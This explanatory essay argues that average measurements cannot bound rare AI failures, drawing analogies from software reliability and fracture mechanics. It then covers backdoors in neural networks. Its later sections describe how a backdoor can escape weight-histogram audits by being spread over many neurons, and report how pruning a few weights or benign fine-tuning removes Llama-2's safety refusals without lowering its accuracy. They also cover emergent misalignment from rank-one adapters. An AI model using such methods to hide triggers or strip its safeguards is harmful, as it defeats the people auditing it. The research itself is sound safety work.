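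Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

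Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could extrapolate from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing is practical only for a system that, unlike a popular chatbot, handles few inputs and can run much faster in tests than in normal use. If a program receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough.

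In the same year Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, the chance that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failure will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours before saying that it will more likely than not run for a billion more. Only strong prior beliefs can reduce the testing needed, and those beliefs need evidence of their own. Someone who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours by testing for only a thousand must essentially believe that figure before the test begins.

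Mechanical engineers can gather evidence that a part will rarely fail by overloading it. If a beam holds three times its working load, it will probably hold the working load for a long time. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this reasoning usually doesn't work for software, where failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events and seldom from too much of some identifiable stress. A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase is an extreme case, because harder arithmetic or heavier traffic doesn't bring the model any closer to triggering it.

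Running several independently written programs and comparing their answers helps, but less than one might expect, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 10,000. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail together once in 100 million inputs. But if all the failures fall among the hardest 0.1% of inputs, where each program fails 10% of the time, each still has the same average failure rate, but both fail together once in 100,000 inputs.

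Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that their basic message still held, but objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the budget. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubt then is whether the test setup and the judge of the answers can be trusted. The same doubt applies when another model grades a language model's answers. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, three million tests of a model with failure probability p = 10⁻⁶ produce about 300 false alarms and about three real failures. If the grader cannot recognize a certain kind of harm, a test with no flagged answers puts no upper limit on how often that harm occurs.

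### When an average does limit the tail

An average of the harm itself is much more informative than an average of the loss. Let H be a measure of harm that is never negative. Markov's inequality states that

P(H ≥ a) ≤ E[H] / a

Inputs with a harm score H of at least a contribute at least a·P(H ≥ a) to the mean, and other inputs cannot offset this because H is never negative. If catastrophes score 100 and the mean is at most 0.0001, the probability of a catastrophe is at most one in a million.

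By the inequality, if we know only that the mean harm is at most m, we can rule out harm of severity a with probability above m/a. We can't rule it out at probability m/a or lower, because a model that causes harm a with probability m/a, and none otherwise, has a mean of exactly m. To rule out catastrophes of severity a with probability p or higher, we must therefore know that the mean harm is below ap. With ordinary sampling, that again takes about 3/p clean tests. A calculation from the weights might reach the necessary precision with less computation, which is the aim of methods for estimating probabilities too small to sample.

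Higher moments give tighter limits, since Markov's inequality also applies to powers of a quantity. For the Gaussian with the extra point, the second moment limits the probability of values of size 8 or more to less than 1.6%. The fourth moment lowers this limit to 0.07%. A description that included an accurate tenth moment would lower it to 1.9×10⁻⁶, less than twice the true probability.

Glasgow and Bruna bound the mean square of the gap between a finite network and its infinite-width limit. Markov's inequality applies here too, so the share of inputs on which the gap is at least a is at most the mean square divided by a². If the mean square is 10⁻⁶, the two networks can differ by 1 or more on at most one input in a million. If the mean square shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of neurons, and the constant is 1 for illustration, it takes a billion neurons to guarantee that such differences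 occur on at most one input in a billion. At any practical width, a mean-square bound therefore does not rule out that two networks with the same limit disagree on a trigger.

Other assumptions can replace precision. If a total has many independent terms, none above a known cap, the probability of a large deviation falls exponentially with the number of terms, and it is enough to know the mean and the cap. If harm changes only gradually between inputs, a severe case has many moderately bad neighbors, which may be common enough to show up in the average. But in high dimensions, even a large neighborhood of a point can have negligible probability. All these guarantees hold only for the distribution over which the average was taken, or for others that do not raise the probability of dangerous inputs too much.

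### Rare errors close to ordinary inputs

A dangerous input can be improbable and still be close to ordinary ones. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong, and most image classifiers that are otherwise accurate are vulnerable to them. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies the problem with artificial data whose properties can be calculated exactly. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same center, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the network has to decide which sphere the point is on.

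"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. It made no errors on 20 million new points, so the 3/n rule puts its error rate below 1.5×10⁻⁷. The researchers then moved ordinary points along their spheres, step by step, in the direction that raised the loss. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

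Geometry accounts for this. In 500 dimensions, any one coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045, so nearly all of the sphere lies close to any given equator. The error set that is on average farthest from everything else is a cap around one pole. A cap that covers a millionth of the sphere starts 4.75 typical coordinate lengths above the equator, at a height of about 0.21, and a random point is therefore only about that far away. Gilmer and colleagues proved that, for any classifier with error rate μ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order

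Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is now the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. This grows very slowly as errors become rarer. In 500 dimensions, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a billion raises the limit only from about 0.10 to 0.27.

A simpler network in the same study shows how an average can hide faults. After a change of coordinates, it computes α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1 and assigns the point to one of the two spheres according to the sign. It classifies every point correctly if and only if every coefficient αᵢ lies between 0.59 and 1. At a typical point, all the squares are small and of similar size, so the result depends mostly on the average coefficient, but at a point on one axis it depends only on that axis's coefficient. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the network on a million examples, it made no errors on 20 million test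 points, although well over half of its coefficients were outside the permitted range. They estimate the error rate of such networks as 10⁻¹¹ in one part of the paper and 10⁻²⁰ in another. Both estimates come from the central limit theorem, which is unreliable that far from the mean, but the true rate is clearly too low for ordinary testing to measure.

They also started one network from coefficients that were all correct and continued training it to reduce the average loss. The average loss fell further, but the training introduced errors that sharply raised the worst-case loss, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again.

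Later work showed that robustness is possible on the spheres. Random points on the inner sphere are about √2 apart, and those on the outer sphere about 1.84. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) links points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above √2, so the inner points form one cluster and the outer points stay isolated. A small change to a test point does not alter this pattern. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) converts an accurate classifier into one with a proven guarantee, though on the spheres the guarantee covers smaller changes than the best possible classifier could withstand. Both results are consistent with the theorem, which limits only classifiers that make some errors. With enough training data, Gilmer and colleagues' simpler network also learned a perfect solution.

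Real images may also have more structure than a uniform sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the theorem as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The theorem applies even less directly to text. A similar theorem holds for random strings. Among strings of 1,000 random bits, a random string is on average at most 83 bit changes away from any set with a total probability of one in a million, whereas two random strings differ in about 500 places. But ordinary prompts are nothing like random bits. Ten word insertions can add a ten-word trigger phrase to any prompt, but an attacker or auditor who does not know the phrase may find no gradual rise in the loss that leads to it.

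## Why the average stiffness of a material does not give its strength

Engineers can usually predict a solid's stiffness, the force needed to stretch it by a given amount, from averages over its parts. Its strength, the force at which it breaks, often depends on its single worst part. According to *Statistical Models of Fracture*, by Alava, Nukala and Zapperi, elastic stiffness depends only on average quantities, whereas brittle failure depends on the highest stresses anywhere in the sample, and so on the highest moments of the stress distribution.

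To homogenize a composite, an engineer takes a small representative block, imagines stretching it by a fixed average amount, and solves the equations of elasticity for the uneven stresses inside. The effective stiffness is the average stress divided by the average strain (the relative stretch).

### A bar with one bad segment

In a bar of 1,000 equal segments joined end to end, every segment carries the same force, and their stretches add up. If a test load stretches each segment by one micrometre, the whole bar lengthens by 1,000 micrometres. If one segment has half the normal stiffness, it stretches by two micrometres under the same load, so the bar lengthens by 1,001 micrometres and its stiffness falls by about 0.1%. If that segment also has a tenth of the normal strength, the bar breaks at a tenth of the normal load, so its strength falls by 90%.

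The effective stiffness is exactly right in this example. But a bar whose soft segment had full strength would have the same stiffness and hold ten times the load, so measuring overall stiffness could not distinguish the two bars. Strain gauges on every segment would reveal the soft one, since it stretches twice as far as its neighbors, but not a segment that was weak but had normal stiffness.

The arrangement of the parts matters as much as their quality. If 1,000 equally stiff strands hang side by side and one has a tenth of the normal strength, that strand snaps early, the other 999 take over its load, and the bundle loses only 0.1% of its strength. *Size effects in statistical fracture* (Alava, Nukala and Zapperi, 2009) reviews the theory of such bundles. Suppose the strands' strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the load on each surviving strand reaches x, a fraction 1 −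 x of the strands is left, so the bundle carries x(1 − x) per original strand. The maximum is 0.25, at x = 0.5, and nearly the same for ten thousand strands as for ten million. If the same ten thousand strands were tied end to end, the average breaking load would be about 0.0001.

Equal load sharing is a mean-field approximation that lets us predict strength from averages. In real solids, a broken part passes most of its load to its neighbors, which may then break too. In simple models of bundles with local sharing, the strength per strand falls slowly, in proportion to 1/log N, as the number of strands N grows.

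### Weibull's weakest link

Leonardo da Vinci hung a basket from a metal wire, filled it slowly with sand, and noticed that long wires broke under less weight than short ones. This happens because a longer wire has more places where a serious flaw can occur. In a uniform material, length would not affect strength, and some later commentators supposed that Leonardo had confused length with diameter. According to *Is Wood a Material?* (2022), artisans had known for centuries that short ropes are stronger than long ones, although Galileo and Thomas Young convinced themselves by logic that this was impossible.

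The Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull turned this into a formula. If one link of a chain breaks under a load with probability P, a chain of n independent links survives with probability (1 − P)ⁿ. For a solid of volume V, the usual form of the result is

P(failure at stress σ) = 1 − exp[−(V/V₀)(σ/σ₀)^m]

where V₀ is a reference volume, σ₀ is a typical strength for that volume, and the exponent m is large when strength varies little between specimens. The average strength is proportional to V^(−1/m). With m = 10, a volume a thousand times larger is about half as strong, since 1000^(−1/10) ≈ 0.50. Bertalan, Shekhawat and colleagues (2014), in *Fracture strength*, give typical exponents above 30 for metals, 5 to 20 for ceramics, and 2 to 4 for biological materials such as nacre. For m = 30, the same increase in size costs only about a fifth of the strength, but for m = 3 it costs nine tenths.

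The formula describes the tail of the distribution, where data are scarce. Weibull (1951), in *A Statistical Distribution Function of Wide Applicability*, chose the power law because it was the simplest function that met the general conditions, and thought it "utterly hopeless" to expect a theoretical basis for the distribution of material strength. The resulting distribution fitted 389 measurements of the yield strength of a steel much better than a normal distribution did. The fit also included a stress of 38.57 kilograms per square millimetre below which no specimen would yield, but 389 specimens cannot rule out that one in a million would yield at a lower stress.

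### Breakdown in random networks

In the late 1980s the physicists Duxbury, Leath and Beale studied a model of how the weakest link arises. They took a grid of identical electrical fuses, removed a small fraction at random, and then applied a voltage across the grid. Conductance corresponds to stiffness and current to stress, and a fuse burns out when its current passes a threshold.

The conductance of a large grid depends on the fraction removed and hardly at all on the grid's size. The breakdown current depends on the worst gap, because current that has to go around a row of missing fuses crowds into the fuses at its two ends. If 10% are missing, the chance that four particular neighbors are all missing is one in 10,000. A grid with 10,000 positions should therefore have about one gap of four in a row, a grid with a million positions one of six, and a grid with a trillion one of twelve.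 The longest gap grows with the logarithm of the size, and Alava and colleagues give the average strength as

A / (B + C log V)

with constants A, B and C. An infinitely large grid would have no strength at all, although its conductivity would be close to normal.

Duxbury and coworkers' theory was not rigorous. It assumed that few fuses were missing and that once the first fuse burns out, the grid is practically certain to fail. When the fuses' thresholds range down to zero, many fuses burn out before the grid fails, and simulations match neither Weibull's formula nor the logarithmic one.

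Bertalan and colleagues found a related problem with coarse-graining, the step-by-step removal of fine detail. They gave every fuse in a grid a strength drawn from a Weibull distribution with an exponent of 25. If the weakest fuse alone determined the grid's strength, that strength would follow the same distribution, shifted according to the grid's size. Small grids followed it, but larger ones, up to 128 fuses on a side, deviated from it. Because the fuses interact, even the correct tail for each fuse's strength was not enough to predict the tail for the whole grid. Crack lengths were not enough either, because the standard conversion from crack length to strength was inaccurate in simulations of brittle materials. Bertalan and colleagues attribute this to bridging between cracks.

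### Extreme fields that homogenization hides

The mathematician Robert Lipton has worked on recovering the local extremes that averaging removes. His paper *Homogenization and field concentrations in heterogeneous media* gives an example with heat. A material with conductivity 1 contains many small spheres, each with conductivity 2 along its radius and 0.75 perpendicular to it. The composite's effective conductivity is exactly 1, as if the spheres were absent, but the local temperature gradient is unbounded.

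Under a uniform temperature gradient, the temperature outside the spheres is also unchanged, so thermometers there would not detect them. Inside each sphere, the gradient grows toward the center as the inverse square root of the distance from it. At a hundredth of the radius from the center, the gradient is between five and ten times the applied one, and in the mathematical model it has no upper limit. It exceeds ten times the applied gradient in less than a millionth of each sphere's volume. The homogenized solution omits this increase, and Lipton concludes that criteria for the start of failure based on that solution alone "will be optimistic".

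The remedy is to keep some information about the small scale. For each point of the structure, one solves for the field in a single representative cell, which shows how the microstructure multiplies the homogenized gradient there. Averaging the p-th power of the resulting gradient over the cell gives a lower bound on the p-th moment of the true gradient when the microstructure is very fine. In the example with the spheres, all moments below the sixth are finite and the rest are infinite. The second moment alone would not reveal the infinite ones, much as the variance in the Gaussian example barely changed with the extra point at 8.

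*Assessment of the local stress state through macroscopic variables* (Lipton, 2003) goes further and bounds the maximum stress. The engineer applies the homogenized stress at each point to the representative cell and records the highest local stress in each component material. If these values stay below a limit throughout a region, then so does the true stress at almost every point there, once the microstructure is fine enough, though how fine it must be can vary from point to point. The homogenized field can also overestimate stress. At the free edge of a two-layer laminate, a homogenized model predicts a large rise in stress, but Pagano and Yuan found a much smaller rise when they included the individual fibers in the calculation.

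With less information, engineers can guarantee only that some loads are unsafe. *The macroscopic effect of the microstructure on strength*, a summary of Lipton's research at Louisiana State University, describes a case where the engineer knows only the proportions of the two materials in a composite. Alali and Lipton derived a lower bound on the highest local stress that holds for every arrangement with those proportions. Engineers can use this bound to identify loads that will certainly overstress the composite, but not to show that any other load is safe, since a bad arrangement may concentrate stress far more than the best one does.

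### How engineers build safe bridges anyway

Bridge engineers still use homogenized stiffness to work out how a structure bends and how its members share the load. For failure they add fracture mechanics, the theory of how cracks grow, which goes back to A. A. Griffith's work in the early 1920s. As a crack lengthens, the elastic energy it releases grows with the square of its length, but the energy needed to break bonds grows only in proportion to the length. Beyond a critical length, growth releases more energy than it costs and the crack runs. Turned around, this gives the stress that a plate with a crack of size a can bear:

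σ = K / √(πa)

The toughness K is a property of the material, so engineers can measure it on other specimens of the same steel. The crack size a varies from plate to plate, so they have to measure or limit it for each plate.

For example, a wide steel plate with a toughness of 100 MPa√m, under a stress of 200 MPa, can tolerate a central crack up to about 160 millimetres long. If cold weather halves the toughness, the limit drops to about 40 millimetres. If inspectors reliably find 10-millimetre cracks, and traffic takes at least 12 years to lengthen one to 40 millimetres, inspections every four years give them at least two chances to find the crack before it reaches that limit.

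Safety margins protect against some of the flaws that inspectors miss. Under Weibull's formula with m = 10, a part loaded to half its typical strength σ₀ has about a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and at a quarter of σ₀ the chance is about one in a million. With m = 5, a part loaded to a quarter of σ₀ still fails about once in 1,000 cases, so the reliability of a margin depends on how well designers know the tail of the strength distribution. Designers also add redundancy so that a structure behaves less like a chain and more like a bundle. Advanced composites, for instance, are meant to suffer many small failures before the final one.

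The basic version of the theory of flaws assumes a uniform, elastic material without earlier damage. *Fracture Analysis of Concrete Structures* (2025) calls it inherently unsuitable for concrete, a mixture of stones, sand and cement paste in which many small cracks form. Predicting the failure load of a large concrete structure from small laboratory samples remains difficult.

### From cracks to backdoors

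Weibull pointed out that the weakest-link argument applies whenever an event in any part counts as an event in the whole, and gave electrical insulation, light bulbs and human death as examples. It also applies to a chatbot if one catastrophic answer counts as a failure of the service. The chance of a long run of queries without a catastrophe has the same form as the chain's chance of survival, with queries as the links. In the usual mean-field limits, neurons are more like strands that share a load equally, since each contributes a small part of the output. A network can therefore have many redundant neurons and still fail because of a single catastrophic answer.

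This part of the comparison supports the argument about averages, but the engineers' remedies are harder to transfer, partly because they rely on flaws being random. A manufacturer who breaks a few hundred ceramic rods can estimate m and σ₀ for the next rod, since the same process made them all. Those estimates don't apply to a rod that a saboteur has secretly drilled. Someone who plants a backdoor in a network can likewise choose a trigger that the usual tests will miss. Training can have a similar effect without an attacker, just as a factory that reworks every rod that fails a standard test will tend to ship rods whose remaining flaws lie where the test puts no load.

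Loads are also harder to predict for a network than for a bridge. Bridge designers know roughly what loads to expect from trucks, wind and temperature, and Lipton's bound on local stress takes the load and the microstructure as given. The load that triggers a backdoor is an input that perhaps nobody has tried, and overload tests do not help to find it. A comparable bound for a network, of the kind Greenspan and colleagues hope for, would have to cover that input. Bridge engineers have occasionally missed a kind of load too. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge allowed for the steady push of much stronger winds, but in 1940 a wind of about 65 kilometres an hour set the deck twisting until it collapsed.

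Networks might have an advantage over steel beams in inspection. Developers can read every weight exactly, copy the network, and test it as often as they like without wearing it out, whereas inspectors cannot see every grain of a beam. But beam inspectors know to look for cracks. A crack sits in one place, disturbs the stress around it, and has a length that appears in the formula for strength. It is much less clear what to measure in a backdoor. One candidate is the number of weights that carry it, and a small number would at least make the backdoor a local flaw.

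## How few parameters a dangerous behavior needs

On paper, a single neuron can carry a backdoor. Take the mean-field network, whose output is 1/n times the sum of its neurons' contributions aᵢ s(wᵢ·x). Suppose that it has n = 10,000 neurons, that every outgoing weight aᵢ lies between −5 and 5, and that s never exceeds 1 in size on ordinary inputs. An attacker picks one neuron and sets its incoming weights so that s(w·x) is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. (This is easy if, for example, one input coordinate is nonzero only when the trigger is present.) The attacker then gives the neuron an outgoing weight of nA, where A is the desired change in the output. On a triggered input, the neuron now contributes

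(1/n) · nA · 1 = A

and on any other input it contributes nothing. Ordinary outputs lose only the neuron's old contribution, which was at most 5/10,000.

For A = 1, the new outgoing weight is 10,000. In a histogram of the outgoing weights, one neuron in 10,000, or 0.01%, has moved. This share shrinks as the network gets wider, and with ten million neurons it would be 0.00001%. A description that records only the fraction of neurons in each range of weights therefore misses the backdoor.

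Adding either the largest weight or the mean squared outgoing weight to the description would reveal the change. The largest weight rises from 5 to 10,000, and the mean square, which was at most 25, rises by about 10,000. The cap must also cover incoming weights, because if s is the common activation function max(0, z), the attacker can leave the outgoing weight at 1 and make the incoming weights 10,000 times larger instead.

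Spreading the backdoor across many neurons removes the need for large weights. If k neurons respond to the trigger, each needs an outgoing weight of only nA/k. That is 100 each for 100 neurons, and 5 each for 2,000 neurons, a fifth of the network. A weight of 5 is within the original range, and the weight needed is still 5 if a fifth of ten million neurons respond. The backdoor is then part of the infinite-width limit. A fifth of the density ρ has moved, and anyone with the full density could compute the response to the trigger. A summary of the density might not show the backdoor, though. Mei and colleagues compared histograms of weight-vector lengths, which was enough for their symmetrical task, but a vector's length does not show which inputs the neuron responds to.

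### Neurons lost at random

Wide networks often keep working when a few neurons fail. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) analyzed this in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* for brain-like hardware in which each neuron fails independently, with a probability p of at most about one in 1,000, and outputs zero from then on. They compared two simple networks, each with n inputs that all equal 1. The first outputs the average of its inputs, and failures give its output a variance of about p/n. The second outputs only its first input, so its variance is about p however large n is. With p = 0.001 and n = 10,000, the standard deviations are about 0.0003 and 0.03. The standard deviation describes the second network poorly, because its output is exactly right 999 times out of 1,000 and zero the other time.

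El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that deeper networks also have a variance of order 1/n, provided that they approach a continuum limit in which neighboring neurons do similar things. That condition excludes networks like the one that relies on its first input. The theorem also covers only random failures, and they acknowledge that the worst choice of failures can be much more damaging. If each neuron had a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the attacker's neuron would almost always keep working, and ordinary outputs would not change if it failed. A network's tolerance of random damage is therefore not evidence that all of its neurons are unimportant.

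### Sufficient, necessary and small

"Few parameters carry this behavior" can mean that changing a small set of parameters is sufficient to produce the behavior, or that a small set is necessary, so the behavior disappears without it. It sometimes means instead that the change to the weights has a small norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A set of components can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. If a behavior needs three components to work together, removing any one of them stops it, but activating one alone doesn't produce it. If each of the three can produce the behavior by itself, activating one is enough, but removing one doesn't stop it.

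Changing fewer parameters can require a larger total change. When k neurons contribute equally to the backdoor, the change in their outgoing weights has a norm of about nA/√k. For n = 10,000 and A = 1, that is 10,000 for one neuron, 1,000 for a hundred, and 100 for all 10,000. In the lazy regime, where the sum is scaled by 1/√n, the whole network can produce the same response if each outgoing weight changes by 0.01, for a total norm of 1. The remaining difficulty is to choose changes that cancel on ordinary inputs.

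Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, work out the smallest change to one layer that alters a network's output on chosen inputs and preserves it on the others. If Z lists the activations that enter the layer, one column for each input, and D lists the required changes in what the layer passes on, the answer is

ΔW = D Z⁺

where Z⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a generalization of the matrix inverse. The derivation assumes that the later layers are invertible near the outputs in question. When only one input has to get a new output, ΔW has rank one, which means that a single column of numbers times a single row produces the whole matrix. Its norm is the size of the required change divided by the length of the part of the trigger's activation that ordinary activations can't reproduce. A trigger that puts the network in an unusual internal state therefore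 needs only a small change.

For example, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. If the layer's output has to shift by 1 and the unusual part of the activation has length 10, the smallest change to the weights has norm 0.1. This change can be described with only 8,192 numbers, but it generally alters all 16.8 million weights, each by about 0.00002. Whether it involves few parameters depends on which of these one counts. With thousands of varied ordinary inputs, their activations may also be able to reproduce all of the trigger's activation, in which case the formula gives only the best compromise.

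Evans and Tanner also prove a lower limit on how large a weight change must be to alter a classifier's answer. If the current answer on some input outscores the next-best answer by a margin γ, and L limits how fast the scores can change as the weights change, then the weight change must have norm at least γ/(√2 L). An auditor would need the margin on the trigger input to use this limit, but doesn't have that input. Small changes also don't always come from attackers. In Evans and Tanner's experiments, compressing a model by dropping the weaker components of its weight matrices activated backdoors that had no effect on the accuracy of the uncompressed model.

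### Super weights

In the online discussion of gas molecules, someone asked for evidence that small changes to the weights matter, and another participant cited super weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one of the roughly seven billion weights in Meta's Llama-7B to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 70% to 35%, and its answers became gibberish. Removing 7,000 other large weights instead, some larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy only to 69%. Most of the models in the paper had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six.

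The super weight is in an early layer, where it produces one very large activation. Later layers receive this activation at the same position and strength regardless of the prompt, and it lowers the probability of words like "the". Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9%. When Yu and colleagues restored the large activation without the super weight, they recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

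This kind of damage shows up immediately in an average. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose from 5.7 to 1,211 on text from Wikipedia, an increase in loss of about 5.4. Repeated training runs of a smaller language model differed in loss by only about 0.008. Super weights confirm the critic's claim that some weights matter far more than others. But they affect practically every input, unlike a backdoor, which affects almost none, so they are not evidence that a few weights can hide a dangerous behavior.

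In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) later confirmed the collapse in five models for which Yu and colleagues had published the weights' coordinates. In five other models they chose weights by size alone, and removing them had no measurable effect. Checking the largest weights in a real network may therefore turn up many harmless ones, although the same check would expose the attacker's neuron in the mean-field network.

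Subramanian and colleagues also tried to teach a model something new by training only its most important weights. Before this training, OLMo-1B, a small open model, answered 61% of a set of multiple-choice science questions correctly. When they trained only the weights they had identified as super weights, between 100 and 8,192 of them, accuracy fell to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised it to 64%. The weights a model needs most can therefore be a poor choice for training in a new behavior.

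Even a super weight is necessary only if the other weights stay fixed. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post about the same small model, describes deleting a super weight and then training a rank-one patch that recovered about 93% of the lost performance. The patch used a different mechanism, distributed over many weights, instead of recreating the missing one.

### The weights behind refusals

Experiments in which a small change removes a safeguard but leaves ordinary performance intact are more relevant to hidden danger. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights that make Llama-2 chat models refuse harmful requests. They scored each weight by a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. They computed these scores separately on refusals and on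 ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that scored high only on refusals.

Removing fewer than 3% of the weights in this way almost completely stopped the 7-billion-parameter model from refusing. Its accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. Although 3% is a small share, it is about 200 million weights.

Wei and colleagues got a cleaner separation with directions. Any weight matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, up to 4,096 of them in this model's main matrices. In one test they removed the six pieces most important for refusals, after taking out whatever overlapped with the 96 pieces most important for ordinary work. The model then failed to refuse 71% of plainly worded harmful requests, and its accuracy on ordinary tasks was still 58%. A developer who looked only at that accuracy would see no difference. (Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a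 standard refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. This would include gibberish, but a model that keeps its full accuracy is probably not producing much of it.)

Wei and colleagues had to correct for overlap to separate the weights used for refusal from those used for ordinary tasks. When they removed the weights with the highest refusal scores without this correction, accuracy on ordinary tasks dropped to about 35%. A model has to understand a request for help with fraud before it can refuse it, so refusal and ordinary tasks use many of the same weights.

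Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller dataset, can weaken a model's refusals even if the examples are harmless. After fine-tuning on 50 ordinary instructions, the model failed to refuse 91% of harmful requests. The rate was the same with almost half of its weights frozen, starting with those most important for safety, and still 85% with two thirds frozen. An attacker could therefore weaken the refusals without changing the weights they depended on. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism.

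### Rank-one adapters

Developers often fine-tune a model by keeping its original weights fixed and training a small addition called an adapter. A layer with weights W then uses W + BA, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. In a rank-one adapter, B is a single column and A is a single row. In 2025, Turner and coworkers showed that a single rank-one adapter could produce emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior that a model acquires from narrow harmful training data such as bad medical advice.

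Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. They trained a rank-one adapter on risky financial advice and asked the model eight innocuous questions, 50 times each. The misalignment appeared again, but other reported results depended more on the details of training. Turner and coworkers had described a sudden turn in the adapter's direction as the behavior emerged. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn in the first round of training but not when they alternated between safe and risky advice, even though the behavior still changed. At first, training on 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment permanently, even when the model was trained on risky advice again. That effect largely disappeared when the safe answers were as short as the risky ones.

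Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that smaller adapters did more harm than larger ones in one setting. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 pieces of code with undisclosed security flaws and tested it on questions unrelated to code. The share of misaligned answers was 10.4% with a rank-1 adapter, 7.4% with rank 8, 5.1% with rank 32 and 1.3% with rank 64. With full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, it was 0.3%. Drake and Eberstadt think that a small adapter has too little room to learn the narrow task separately, so it strengthens a general misaligned "persona" that the model already represents. The pattern did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model.

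They then repeated the full fine-tuning with a penalty on the norm of the update, to separate the effect of the update's size from that of its number of directions. As the penalty increased, the model stopped writing insecure code, but the share of misaligned answers stayed between 0.1% and 1.1%. Making the update smaller did not reproduce the effect of a low-rank adapter, at least in this single series of runs.

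The misalignment caused by training on bad medical advice was more distributed. Full fine-tuning on this advice led to about 22% misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt then kept only the strongest rank-one pieces of the update. Misalignment rose steadily with the number of pieces they kept, up to 256, so no small set of directions accounted for all of the behavior. Removing the persona direction from the model's activations cut the rate from 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction made no difference. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3.5-27B. Adding a vector to the model's activations caused misalignment without any change to the weights, but the effect grew as the researchers kept more dimensions of the vector.

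These experiments are good evidence that a low-rank change can be enough to produce a broad and complex behavior, because the model already has the abilities involved. However, the behavior in these experiments was not rare. If 10.4% of answers are misaligned, a tester who reads 50 answers has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

### Where backdoors sit

Backdoors are designed to activate rarely, and some depend on a single direction in a network's weights. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that removing one direction from the weights of transformer image classifiers almost always eliminated the backdoor. For a direction v of length 1, the edit replaces W with W − vvᵀW, so that the matrix's output has no component along v. The edit removes one direction out of hundreds or thousands, but it can alter every weight in the matrix.

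The evidence is less clear in language models. Much of the detailed evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of English–French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during the original training. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes it switch to German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the responsible attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, at most about ten heads stood out.

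Many of the same heads also help set the output language when there is no trigger. In the 8-billion-parameter model, five of the ten most important heads for the French trigger were also among the ten most important for ordinary French. For German, the overlap was six. The model has roughly 1,000 heads, so one would expect almost no overlap between two unrelated sets of ten. The trigger thus appears to switch on machinery that the model already had. This fits the earlier suggestion that a few weights could trigger a complex behavior without encoding it. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

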